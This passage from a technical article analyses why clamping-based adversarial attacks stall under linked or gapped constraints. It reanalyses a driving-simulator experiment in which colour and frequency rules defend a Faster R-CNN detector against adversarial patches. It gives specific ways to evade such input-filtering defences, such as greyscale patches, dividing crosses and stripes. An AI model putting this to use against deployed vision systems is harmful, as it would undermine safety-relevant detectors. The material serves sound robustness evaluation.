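| Disconnected | Loan terms of 36 or 60 months | A separate run in each region; evolutionary search; restriction by hand to one region | The search never leaves the region where it started |
| Discrete | Whole-number brightness levels | Rounding followed by a search of nearby values; BPDA if the defence does the rounding; evolutionary search | Rounding cancels small changes |
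| Learned detector | A network that scores how natural an input looks | Selective or orthogonal steps; merging detector and classifier; feature matching | A weighted sum spends the budget on a goal already met |

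## Why clamping after each step can stall an attack

How much clamping weakens an attack depends on the shape of the permitted set. If every pixel has its own limit, clamping barely weakens the attack. If a rule links several values, or leaves a gap between the values it permits, an attack that clamps after every step can stop far short of the most damaging permitted input, and running it for longer may not help.

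### When clamping is exact

Clamping gives the same result as projection under three conditions. Each rule must limit a single value, the permitted values must form one unbroken interval, and the clamp must act on the same values that the attacker uses to measure distance. The squared distance from an input $z$ to a permitted input $u$ is then a sum with one term per value,

$$\lVert z - u \rVert^2 = \sum_i (z_i - u_i)^2,$$

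and no rule makes the choice of one $u_i$ depend on another. The nearest permitted input therefore consists of the nearest permitted value for each pixel. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, confirm that the usual clip in PGD, which keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255, is an exact projection. The order of the two limits makes no difference either. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020), in *On Dykstra's algorithm*, point out that for two overlapping intervals, clamping to either one first gives the nearest point in both.

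Carlini and Wagner tested both clipping after each step and the tanh substitution on plain pixel bounds. With their best loss, both methods fooled a digit classifier every time. The average size of the change was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with tanh.

Clamping a pixel's saturation may not give the nearest colour within the limit. This is easy to overlook because saturation is a single number, but it depends on all three of the pixel's colour values. It is the gap between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. For pure red, (1, 0, 0), and a saturation limit of 0.25, a clamp that keeps hue and brightness fixed gives a pale pink, (1, 0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 1.06. The nearest colour within the limit is a dull dark red, about (0.47, 0.35, 0.35), at a distance of 0.73.

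A budget for the total size of the change also links the pixels. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, and the attacker may make a change of length 0.5. The change (0.3, 0.4) uses the whole budget, but clipping the first pixel from 1.2 to 1 leaves (0.1, 0.4), whose length is only 0.41. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an exact method for finding how much to enlarge the change so that it has the intended length after clipping. Here the factor is 1.22, which takes the second pixel to 0.99.

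### Steps that a projection cancels

An attack can stall even when its projection is exact. Let an attacker control two features and try to solve

$$\max_{a,\,b} \; 2a + b \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le a \le 1, \quad 0 \le b \le 1, \quad a + b \le 1.$$

The best point is (1, 0), with a value of 2. The attack starts at (0.5, 0.5), with a value of 1.5. The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so its sign is (1, 1). A signed step of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.6), which breaks the rule on the sum.

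*TextGrad* (2022), which describes an attack on language models, gives the exact projection for this kind of set. The projection subtracts the same amount from every value and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the amount chosen so that the sum just meets its limit. Here the amount is 0.1, and the projection returns the attack to (0.5, 0.5). Every later step also ends there, whatever the step size, because (0.5 + s, 0.5 + s) projects to (0.5, 0.5) for every positive s.

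The stall comes from the sign function and the projection together. The boundary $a + b = 1$ runs diagonally, and the direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to it. Projection removes exactly the perpendicular part of a step, which in this case is the whole step. The raw gradient can be split as

$$(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, -0.5).$$

Projection removes the first part and keeps the second, which runs along the boundary towards the best point. A step of 0.1 times the gradient goes to (0.7, 0.6), and projection moves it to (0.55, 0.45), where the value is 1.55. Ten of these projected steps reach (1, 0).

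The sign function suits an ordinary pixel budget, where each value may change by the same amount regardless of the others. Moving every value by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign then gives the largest first-order increase in the loss. When the values share a limit, the best step also depends on how much each value affects the loss, and the sign discards that information.

A penalty term can restore it. Let the attacker drop the projection for the sum, keep the clamps to between 0 and 1, and maximise

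$$2a + b - \lambda \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

with signed steps of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the gradient is still (2, 1) while the rule holds, but it becomes (0.5, −0.5) once the rule is broken. The attack then raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The table follows it alongside the other methods; an asterisk marks a point that breaks the rule.

| Step | Signed step, exact projection | Raw gradient, exact projection | Signed step, penalty 1.5 | Signed step, penalty 0.5 |
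|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.6)* | (0.6, 0.6)* |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.5)* | (0.7, 0.7)* |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0.2)* | (1, 1)* |
| 7 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.85, 0.15) | (1, 0) | (1, 1)* |
| 8 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0.1)* | (1, 1)* |
| 10 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1)* | (1, 1)* |
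| Best permitted value found | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

With a penalty weight of 1.5, the attack reaches the best permitted point, (1, 0), in seven steps, the first six of which end outside the permitted set. At (1, 0) the rule holds, so the penalty is zero and the next step raises $b$ to 0.1. The step after that lowers it again, and the cycle repeats. A run of 100 steps visits (1, 0) 47 times but ends at (1, 0.1), which a strict gate rejects. The attack therefore has to check the exact rules after every step and store the best permitted point found so far.

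In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report that the PGD code in three widely used libraries does not check during a run whether it has already found an adversarial input. When PGD succeeds, it often needs fewer than ten steps.

Doldo and colleagues also found that signed steps often cycle under ordinary pixel limits, where clamping is exact. The attack returns to a point it has visited before, computes the same gradient there, and repeats the same moves. They stop the run as soon as a point recurs, which saves up to 96% of the computation and gives the same measured robustness as the full run. A run that cycles will never succeed, but a run from another starting point still might. Stalls on simple pixel limits seem to prevent few successes. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, PGD with a fixed step usually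 comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by a group of attacks that needs much more computation. That result doesn't show that stalls are equally harmless under rules that link several values.

Random restarts help only a little in the two-feature example, because a signed attack that starts inside the permitted set finishes near (1, 0) only if it starts near there. The attack moves diagonally until it meets the boundary, and then stays at that point. From (0.2, 0.1), for example, it ends at (0.55, 0.45).

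A cruder clamp can do better or worse than the exact projection, depending on which feature it corrects. If it always lowers $b$, the attack goes from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) and reaches the best point in five steps. If it always lowers $a$, the attack goes from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.6), then to (0.3, 0.7), and settles at (0, 1), with a value of 1. In this second case, every step weakens the attack after clamping, even though the step itself follows the gradient.

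### Permitted values with a gap

A clamp can also trap an attack on one side of a gap. Suppose a feature may lie between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, and the loss is highest at 0.9. An attack that starts at 0.2 and takes steps of 0.05 reaches 0.3 after two steps. The next step takes the attack to 0.35, and the clamp returns it to 0.3, the nearest allowed value. The attack then repeats this move indefinitely.

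A step from 0.3 crosses the gap only if it is longer than 0.2, so that it lands closer to 0.7 than to 0.3. With steps of 0.25, the attack crosses the gap but then jumps back and forth between 0.7 and 0.95, missing the peak at 0.9. Starting with long steps and shortening them later would avoid both problems.

Clamping less often also lets the attack cross the gap. If the attack keeps its steps of 0.05 but clamps only after every fifth one, it first reaches 0.45 and is clamped back to 0.3. Five more steps take it to 0.55, which is clamped to 0.7, and four further steps take it to 0.9. It crosses because it can now pass the middle of the gap before it is clamped, and the clamp then moves it to the far side.

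Projection changes abruptly at that midpoint. A value of 0.499 goes to 0.3 and a value of 0.501 goes to 0.7, while 0.5 has two nearest permitted values. Noferini and Poloni (2026) recall in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* that every point has a single nearest point in a closed set if and only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. A set with a gap is not convex, and neither is a set with a dent in its boundary.

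### Clamps that undo one another

An attacker who applies a separate clamp for each rule, one after another, can get stuck. For example, a lender's rules might require monthly instalments to be at least 400 and at most half the borrower's income. Suppose a step of the attack produces an income of 600 and an instalment of 500. One clamp lowers the instalment to half the income, 300. The other raises it to 400, which is again more than half the income. Repeating the clamps moves the instalment between 300 and 400 forever. They never reach the nearest valid record, which has an income of 800 and an instalment of 400, because neither clamp changes the income.

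Replacing each clamp with an exact projection onto the set of inputs its rule permits removes the deadlock, if each set is convex and some input satisfies all the rules. Repeated projections then approach an input that satisfies every rule, though often not the one nearest the starting point. Bauschke and colleagues give an example with the rules $b \le 0$ and $a + b \le 0$ and the starting point (1, 1). Projecting onto the first rule's set gives (1, 0), and projecting that onto the second's gives (0.5, −0.5), which satisfies both rules. But the nearest point that satisfies both is (0, 0).

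The order can matter too. In another of their examples, the point (−2, −1) has to be moved to satisfy $a + b = 1$, with both values between −1 and 1. Applying the equation first gives (0, 1), the nearest permitted point, while applying the bounds first gives (0.5, 0.5). Such errors can keep an attack from reaching part of the permitted set, as Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* for attacks that apply a budget and the pixel bounds in turn.

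Dykstra's algorithm corrects the error for convex sets. Before projecting onto a rule's set, it adds back what the previous projection onto that set removed. In the example with (1, 1), successive rounds end at (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, −0.25) and (0.125, −0.125), approaching the nearest point, (0, 0). *Hard to Forget* (2021), which describes attacks on systems that delete training data from a model on request, uses this algorithm inside PGD to satisfy several limits at once.

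But the algorithm needs enough rounds. Bauschke and colleagues prove that it can stay at one point for an arbitrarily long time before making progress. If it starts at (−11, 12) with the equation and bounds above, their formula shows that the point it computes within the bounds stays for 21 rounds at (−1, 1), which does not satisfy the equation. An attack that allowed ten rounds per step would stop there, and its author might wrongly conclude that no better point existed.

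### Clamps that are too strict, and repairs that come too late

Some clamps are stricter than the defence. Capping both features at 0.5 guarantees $a + b \le 1$ but also forbids (1, 0). The best remaining point is (0.5, 0.5), where the value is 1.5. A better optimiser cannot help, because the clamp has removed the better inputs from the search. Feng and colleagues used this kind of clamp when they capped every pixel's saturation, although their rule blacks out a pixel only when its surroundings are both vivid and crowded with different hues.

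The share of permitted inputs lost to clamping grows quickly with the number of values. If $n$ values between 0 and 1 may sum to at most 1, capping each at $1/n$ keeps a fraction $n!/n^n$ of the permitted volume. This is half for two values, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. Volume is only a rough guide to what an attacker loses, since most permitted inputs are harmless. But the clamp removes all the inputs that concentrate the total in a few important values, and these may be the most useful to the attacker.

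Repairing the input only after the attack has finished causes the opposite problem. An attack that ignores the limit on the sum goes to (1, 1), where the value is 3. The nearest permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), where the attack began, so the repair undoes all of the attack's progress. Simonetto and colleagues built the rules into each step of their attack on tabular data because of failures like this.

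A late repair matters more when it is large relative to the change the attack relies on. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels shifts each by at most half a level. Carlini and Wagner note that this rarely spoils a simple attack that changes every pixel by 10% of the full range. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so rounding can undo them.

Moving the clamp into the loss creates another problem. The attack can then give a pixel any value, but it computes the loss on a clipped copy of the image. If a long step takes a pixel to 1.3, the model receives 1, and small changes to the pixel do not affect the loss. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, even if a lower value would be better. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with the loss that worked best, this method always succeeded, but it needed an average change of 4.11, about a fifth larger than the change needed when clipping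 after each step.

### What convergence theory guarantees

The standard theory covers a more careful method than the usual attack. According to *Projected Gradient Methods*, a textbook treatment, the method must follow the raw gradient of a smooth function, project exactly onto a convex set, and choose each step size by a search that ensures enough improvement. Any point the method converges to is then stationary, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small permitted move would improve the function. A constant step size also works if it is small enough.

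A stationary point is guaranteed to be the best one only if the function being maximised is concave, so that it has no separate lower peaks. A neural network's loss is not concave. Even with convex constraints and exact projection, the theory guarantees only that an attacker will reach a point that small moves cannot improve.

Signed steps also lose that guarantee. In the two-feature example, (0.5, 0.5) is not stationary, because moving to (0.55, 0.45) raises the value. Tao and colleagues describe a signed step as a gradient step with each component divided by its absolute value, which changes (2, 1) into (1, 1). Schmidt, Kim and Sra warn in *Projected Newton-type Methods in Machine Learning* that a rescaled step followed by an ordinary projection may fail to improve the objective at any step size, as happens here.

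One remedy is to use the same scaling when measuring distance in the projection. The squared change in $a$ then has twice the weight of the squared change in $b$, so (0.6, 0.6) projects to about (0.53, 0.47) and the attack moves in the right direction again.

Rescaling does much less harm when each value has only its own bounds. Schmidt, van den Berg and colleagues (2009) explain in *Optimizing Costly Functions with Simple Constraints* that, with separate constraints, a rescaled direction still improves the objective after projection. The convergence proof also requires the scaling factors to stay within fixed limits. Signed steps break this condition because they divide each component by its own size, so the scaling factor grows without limit as the component approaches zero. The step therefore never shrinks near a peak. If a loss peaks at 0 and the attack reaches 0.05, a step of 0.1 takes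 it to −0.05, and the next takes it back to 0.05.

Signed steps can fail even without constraints. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) gives examples of this on smooth, bowl-shaped functions with a single lowest point. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) describes a two-variable problem whose best point is (0, 0). Starting from (1, 1), every signed step moves along (1, −1) or its reverse, so the two values always sum to 2 and the search never gets closer to (0, 0) than where it started.

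A tester can detect this kind of stall by taking a raw gradient step, projecting the result exactly, and measuring how far the point has moved. Schmidt, van den Berg and colleagues use this test to decide when to stop. From (0.5, 0.5), a full step of (2, 1) leads to (2.5, 1.5), which projects to (1, 0). The point has moved by 0.71, so the attack had stalled at a point that was not stationary. From (1, 0), the same test returns to (1, 0), so that point is stationary.

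In the example with a gap, this test's result depends on the length of the raw step. From 0.3, a step shorter than 0.2 projects back to 0.3, so the test misses the better values beyond the gap. A longer step crosses the gap and shows that the attack had stalled. Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, prove that projected gradient descent can still converge quickly on some non-convex sets, provided it starts close enough to the best point and the objective has suitable curvature. An attacker who starts from an ordinary input does not know whether that input is close enough, and a network's loss may not have the required curvature.

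### Penalties with the wrong weight

Penalties avoid these stalls only if their weight suits the problem. With a weight of 0.5 in the two-feature example, the attack climbs to (1, 1) and stays there. The penalised objective is 2.5 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, 0), so even an ideal optimiser would end at the infeasible point. The start is the only feasible point in the run, so storing the best feasible point recovers no more than the stalled projection did.

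A heavy penalty can also fail. With a weight of 3, the penalised objective has its maximum at the correct point, (1, 0). But at (0.6, 0.6) its gradient is (−1, −2), so the signed step leads back to (0.5, 0.5), and the attack alternates between these two points forever. Signed steps make progress only if the weight is large enough to push $b$ down but too small to push $a$ down, which here means between 1 and 2.

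The example with a gap needs a different penalty weight from the example with the shared limit. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the feature up to 0.9, and the penalty is the distance to the nearest permitted value. With a weight of 1.5, which worked for the shared limit, the penalty rises faster than the loss beyond 0.3, so the attack turns back. With a weight of 0.5, which failed for the shared limit, the attack crosses the gap and reaches 0.9.

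Sometimes no fixed weight works well throughout a search. Carlini and Wagner found this when they used cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, in an attack that balanced misclassification against the size of the change. The loss's average gradient was about one millionth near the original image but about one half near the closest adversarial one. A weight large enough for the attack to make progress at the start was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the attack produced larger changes than necessary. If a penalty attack with a single weight does no better than clamping, the tester may have chosen a poor weight.

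## A controlled experiment: colour and frequency rules against patches in a driving simulator

Feng and colleagues found that a clamped attack fell short against a real detector. They applied three rules about colour and fine detail to the detector's input, then ran two adaptive attacks against the combined system. One attack clamped its colours after every step. The other used only greys and did about five times as much damage, even though the clamping attack had more colours to choose from. The experiment appears in the first version of their paper, from May 2022; a retitled version followed in December 2024.

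### The simulator and the detector

The images come from CARLA, a simulator that renders realistic street scenes. Feng and colleagues obtained them through Armory, an open test bed for comparing defences. Researchers from several companies and a university built Armory and related tools under Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and the programme aimed to measure new defences in more realistic scenarios.

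In the scenario Armory's *Scenarios* describes for this task, each image contains a green screen, which the attacker fills with a patch meant to degrade the detector. Feng and colleagues' data include 4,727 training images and 165 validation images, each with a depth map that records how far away every visible point is.

The detector is Faster R-CNN, a standard model that first proposes regions of an image and then labels them. Feng and colleagues used Armory's pretrained version without retraining it. On clean images it scores 44.67% mAP and finds about 53% of the labelled objects with a confidence above 0.5. The labels include many small boxes that match no actual object, which may partly explain the low scores.

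### The three rules

The frequency rule detects fine texture on flat surfaces. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. A block's score is the sum of the sizes of the 16 weights for patterns that are fine both across and down. The rule ignores blocks that contain an edge in the depth map, because a real object usually stands out from its background in depth, while a flat patch has no such edges inside it. The rule then smooths the scores and finds the largest high-scoring region. It blacks out the rectangle around that region if the region covers at least 3,000 pixels and fills at least 70% of the rectangle, and the rectangle's average score is at least 300.

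The saturation rule targets areas where vivid colours are crowded together. For each pixel, it sorts the hues in a window of 9 by 9 pixels into 16 bins. If the window contains at least 11 hues and its mean saturation is at least 64, the rule turns the central pixel black. OpenCV's *Color conversions* gives the image library's saturation scale as 0 to 255, so 64 is about 25%.

The rare-colour rule divides the range of each colour channel into 16 parts, which makes 4,096 bins. It permits a bin only if the training images contain, on average, more than one pixel from that bin per image. This leaves 1,362 permitted bins, and the rule changes any colour outside them to the nearest permitted colour.

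Feng and colleagues chose the main thresholds to restrict attacks as much as possible while disturbing ordinary images as little as possible. They counted how many pixels each rule changed, in images of about 480,000 pixels:

| Rule | Natural pixels changed per training image | Natural pixels changed per test image | Adversarial pixels changed per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 431 | 46 | 6,678 |
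| Saturation | 33 | 8 | 5,874 |
| Rare colours | 286 | 4,798 | 2,813 |
| All three | 748 | 4,853 | 7,579 |

None of the rules lowered mAP on clean images. The frequency and saturation rules separate patches from scenery well. The rare-colour rule separates them poorly on the test images, where it changed more natural pixels than adversarial ones. The saturation rule needs both of its conditions, because with the hue count alone it would have changed 1,320 natural pixels per training image instead of 33. But requiring both lets an attacker avoid the rule by using either fewer hues or duller colours.

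### The three attacks

All three attacks are versions of Robust DPatch, from Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019). Robust DPatch applies PGD to a patch and clamps the pixel values to between 0 and 1. It randomly varies the patch's position, angle, size and brightness at each step, so that the finished patch does not depend on one exact placement.

Lee and Kolter had already found that a constrained attack can fail because of its objective. An older attack, DPatch, pushes the detector towards a chosen false answer, and its original version allowed pixel values outside the valid image range. Lee and Kolter clipped DPatch and the newer Robust DPatch to that range and tested both on a detector that scored 50.3% without a patch. DPatch lowered the score to 34.7%, and Robust DPatch lowered it to 10.4%. Restarting and retuning DPatch did not help much. Both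 attacks had the same pixel limits, so a tester who tried only DPatch would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

Feng and colleagues used the method in three ways:

- The non-adaptive attack optimises an ordinary colour patch and takes no account of the rules.
- The greyscale attack removes all colour from the patch and paints a white cross, eight pixels wide, through its middle. Mike Tan and the GARD evaluation team, who were outside the group that designed the defence, supplied this attack.
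- The clamping attack also puts a cross through the patch, but the cross starts grey and the attack can change its colour. After each step, the attack lowers every pixel's saturation to at most 64 and moves every rare colour to the nearest permitted one.

The cross is meant to get past the frequency rule, probably by dividing the patch into pieces too small to trigger it. For example, a square patch of 7,600 pixels is about 87 pixels wide. A cross with lines eight pixels wide would leave four blocks of about 1,560 pixels each, well under the rule's minimum of 3,000.

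Each attack ran for 100 steps of size 0.05, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker could change pixels inside the patch by any amount.

### How much damage each attack did

The table gives the results with all three rules active. A false box is a predicted box with confidence above 0.5 that does not sufficiently overlap any labelled object, following the definition in Armory's *metrics package*.

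| Detector | Attack | mAP | Points lost | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 44.67% | – | 0.81 |
| Undefended | Non-adaptive | 19.33% | 25.34 | 7.2 |
| Defended | None | 44.67% | – | 0.79 |
| Defended | Non-adaptive | 44.33% | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Defended | Clamping | 43.33% | 1.34 | 1.3 |
| Defended | Greyscale | 38.00% | 6.67 | 3.3 |

If Feng and colleagues had tried only the clamping attack, the defence would have appeared to prevent 95% of the damage a patch does to the undefended detector. The greyscale attack lowers that figure to 74%. They summarised the defence's robustness using the lower score, 38.00%, from the greyscale attack.

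The patches did nearly all their damage by adding false boxes. Even on the undefended detector, the share of labelled objects found with a confidence above 0.5 fell only from 52.74% to 51.64%. The attacks rank in the same order by false boxes as by mAP. Compared with the defended detector on clean images, the greyscale patches added about 2.5 false boxes per image and the clamped patches about 0.5.

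The smallest differences may be due to rounding. Every mAP figure in the study is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, as would happen if the software rounded the score for each of three object classes to a whole per cent and then averaged them. If so, the 0.34-point loss under the non-adaptive attack is the smallest the table could show. Such rounding cannot explain the gap of more than five points between the two adaptive attacks.

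### Removing the rules one at a time

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with fewer rules, adjusting the attacks to match. They removed colour from the greyscale attack's patch only when at least one colour rule was active, and clamped saturation only when the saturation rule was active. With the frequency rule alone, both adaptive attacks therefore produced ordinary colour patches with a cross. They differed only in the cross's colour, which was fixed at white in one attack and could vary in the other.

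| Active rules | Non-adaptive | Greyscale (white cross) | Clamping (adjustable cross) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 33.67% | 31.33% | 18.33% |
| Frequency and saturation | 44.33% | 36.67% | 44.67% |
| All three | 44.33% | 38.00% | 43.33% |

The frequency rule gave no protection against the attack with the adjustable cross, which reduced mAP to 18.33%, a point below the undefended detector's score under the original attack. A tester using only non-adaptive patches would have reported an mAP of 33.67% for the same rule.

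mAP returned to its clean value of 44.67% when the saturation rule was added, but the attack had also changed to clamp its colours. If the clamped patches complied with the saturation rule, the rule left them unchanged, and the detector would have received the same patches without it. In that case, clamping removed all 26 points of damage before the patches reached the defence. Running the clamped patches against the frequency rule alone would test this directly, but the study does not report that test.

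Some clamped patches may also have triggered the rule. The attack caps saturation at exactly 64, and the rule applies when the mean is at least 64, so a window with 11 or more hues and every pixel at the cap still triggers it. The study does not report how many pixels the defence blacked out in the clamped patches, so it is unclear whether this happened often. If it did, the failure came from a boundary error that an attacker could easily correct by lowering the cap to 63.

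Adding the rare-colour rule had little effect. Under the greyscale attack, the strongest tried, mAP rose from 36.67% to 38.00%, but false boxes also rose, from 3.0 to 3.3 per image. Under the clamping attack, mAP fell by 1.34 points. The paper describes the rule's effect as an improvement in its text but as a slight decrease in the caption of its results table.

### Greyscale patches inside the clamped region

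The clamping attack could have used the greyscale patches, because clamping saturation would leave them all unchanged. Grey has no saturation, so it is well below the cap of 64, and the attack's cross could be any colour within the same cap, including white. Feng and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their definitions.

The case is simplest when only the frequency and saturation rules are active. Let $G$ be the set of greyscale patches with a white cross and $K$ the set of patches that satisfy the saturation cap. Since $G$ lies inside $K$,

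$$\min_{p \in K} \mathrm{mAP}(p) \;\le\; \min_{p \in G} \mathrm{mAP}(p) \;\le\; 36.67\%,$$

where $p$ stands for a choice of one patch per image. The best possible attack within the cap would leave the detector at 36.67% or less. The clamping attack left it at 44.67%, so it missed patches in its own search region that would have cost the detector at least eight points. The failure was one of optimisation, in the broad sense that includes the choice of loss. The attack maximises the detector's loss, and a patch with a higher loss could still do less harm to mAP.

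With all three rules active, the argument also requires the greys to be permitted colours. All greys fall into 16 of the 4,096 bins, and a bin is permitted if it averages more than one pixel per training image. Street scenes contain a lot of grey road, concrete and cloud, so most or all of the greys are probably permitted. The defence moves any that are not to the nearest permitted colour before the detector receives the image. The clamping attack could have submitted that colour directly, as long as its saturation was no higher than 64.

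The attack failed even when the rare-colour clamp was off, so clamping saturation must have been enough to stall it, unless the error at the boundary was the cause. The rare-colour clamp can also undo the attack's steps, because it leaves many gaps between permitted colours. A step of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels on a 256-level scale. If only one channel changes and two neighbouring bins are forbidden, the gap is 32 levels wide, and a step from its edge falls short of the midpoint, so the clamp undoes it.

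### How a saturation clamp can misdirect an attack

A single pixel can show how such a stall could happen. Suppose that a pixel with red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$ changes the loss by $r - 2g - 2b$, so the attacker gains from raising red but gains more from lowering green and blue. The pixel starts at mid-grey, and each signed step changes every value by 0.05. After each step, the attack caps saturation at 64 out of 255 while keeping hue and brightness fixed, as it would if it changed only the saturation value. The last two columns show an attack that uses only greys.

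| Step | Clamped colour | Loss | Grey level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | −1.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45, 0.45) | −1.25 | 0.45 | −1.35 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.45, 0.45) | −1.20 | 0.40 | −1.20 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.49, 0.49) | −1.30 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| 5 | (0.75, 0.56, 0.56) | −1.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.75, 0.75) | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first step works as intended. From the second step on, the cap requires green and blue to be at least three quarters of red, so raising red also raises them. Each further step adds 0.05 to red and about 0.04 to both green and blue, and the loss falls by 0.10. The attack ends at a pale pink that is worse for the attacker than the original grey, and more steps do not change the colour.

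The greyscale attack has to change all three values together, so it follows their combined effect on the loss, which is $1 - 2 - 2 = -3$ per unit of brightness. It darkens the pixel to black, the best colour within the cap. The clamping attack could also have reached black, but its steps moved the pixel away from it.

Clamping does better with other gradients. If the loss were $r - 0.1g - 0.1b$, the clamped pixel would again end at pale pink, with a loss of 0.85, while the grey pixel would end at white, with a loss of 0.80. Finding out how often the gradients in CARLA pointed the wrong way would require examining the patches.

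### A cap that is stricter than the rule

Judging from the definitions, both adaptive attacks also searched only some of the patches that the defence permits. The clamping attack capped every pixel regardless of its surroundings, which excluded two kinds of patch that the saturation rule allows.

One kind uses few hues. Any window with up to ten hues passes, however vivid they are. For example, a window of pure red and pure blue passes even though it has the highest possible saturation, 255.

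The other kind mixes vivid pixels with grey ones. A window has 81 pixels. If 20 of them are fully saturated and the other 61 are grey, the mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 255}{81} \approx 63,$$

just under the threshold of 64. The 20 vivid pixels could include all 16 hues. The clamping attack would fade every one of them to a quarter of its saturation.

With all three rules active, the rare-colour rule forbids two thirds of the colour bins, probably including many vivid ones. Without it, the attacker could use any of them. Yet the attack restricted to the fewest colours did the most damage. The reverse would happen if each attack had found the best patch it was allowed to use.

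### The authors' reservations and other possible attacks

Feng and colleagues take the weakness of their clamping attack as a sign that the colour rules are hard to attack and that adaptive strategies may need more thought. They think better attacks may exist, and suggest building the rules into the loss, running more steps, and replacing the cross and the cap on every pixel with changes to small, carefully chosen areas. The windows with 61 grey pixels are an example of the last change.

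The greyscale attack always used a white cross. They did not try letting it choose the cross's shade of grey, which their colour results suggest might make it considerably stronger. With colour allowed and only the frequency rule applied, the patch with a white cross lowered the detector's score by 13.34 points, and the patch with an adjustable cross lowered it by 26.34. A greyscale patch with an adjustable cross would still satisfy both the saturation rule and the clamp.

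A patch can also evade the frequency rule without a cross. The rule counts only patterns that are fine both across and down. Vertical stripes one pixel wide have the sharpest edges an image can contain, but they score zero because every row is the same. An attacker could search over striped patches without triggering the rule, although nobody knows whether such patches would fool this detector.

None of the three attacks alters the depth map, which the frequency rule relies on. Armory's version of the task with both colour and depth is designed for an attacker who changes both. An attacker who could create false edges in the depth map, or attach the patch to an uneven surface, might keep the rule from affecting the patch at all.

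### One detector, 100 steps and few images

The study tested one detector in one simulator, so the scores may not carry over to other models or to real streets. The attacks were also short. Feng and colleagues made 100 updates and mention no restarts, whereas Lee and Kolter made up to 300,000 updates and kept the best of five restarts. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists a Robust DPatch run with 2,000 steps of 0.002. A pixel can move about as far in that run as in the study, but the study's steps were 25 times larger, which made its search coarser.

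Robust DPatch may also have been a weak starting point. On 20 undefended test images from a later version of the data, Armory reports that it lowered mAP only from 79% to 72%. Adversarial Patch, another attack, lowered it to 38% in half as many steps and produced almost nine times as many false boxes. According to Armory, Adversarial Patch can compute gradients through the step that fits the patch into the scene, and its version of Robust DPatch cannot. The two versions of the data differ too much for their scores to be compared directly, and Robust DPatch did far more damage in the 2022 study. But the gap between the two attacks makes it less likely that 38.00% is close to the defence's worst case.

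Feng and colleagues do not state how many images they attacked, and report no error margins or repeated runs. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists 31 development images and 30 test images for this task, with patches covering at most 1% of each test image, or 4,800 pixels. The rules changed 7,579 adversarial pixels on average, so the study seems to have used other images, perhaps the 165 in the validation set. Small samples are common with this test bed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) attacks Armory's Faster R-CNN model in the same simulator and uses 20 images. Its researchers had to rebuild every scene because the released data lacked the information needed to render new patches.

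With so few images, a difference of one or two points between attacks, including the apparent effect of the rare-colour rule, could easily be due to chance. The greyscale attack's lead over the clamping attack is larger, at 5.33 points with all three rules and 8.00 with two.

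## Experiments that compare ways of enforcing a constraint

The two adaptive attacks in the driving simulator differed in both their crosses and how they obeyed the colour rules, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of clamping. Several other studies keep the model the same and change how the attack handles the constraints. The choice of method makes little difference for plain pixel bounds if the attack has a good loss function, but for tabular data whose fields depend on one another, it can determine whether the attack fools a network on every record or none.

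### Three ways to respect pixel bounds

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 while attacking a classifier of handwritten digits. They clamped the values after each step, clipped a copy of the image inside the loss, or used the tanh substitution. They paired each method with seven losses and ran all 21 combinations on 1,000 examples. Each attack had to make the classifier output a particular wrong digit.

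Two of the losses measure how far the target digit falls below the highest-scoring other digit. They differ only in that one uses the network's probabilities and the other uses the raw class scores from which the network computes them. The table gives the success rate of attacks with a randomly chosen target digit, and the average size of the change in the successful ones.

| Loss | Clamping after each step | Clipping inside the loss | Tanh substitution |
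|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in raw scores | 100%, size 3.41 | 100%, size 4.11 | 100%, size 3.47 |
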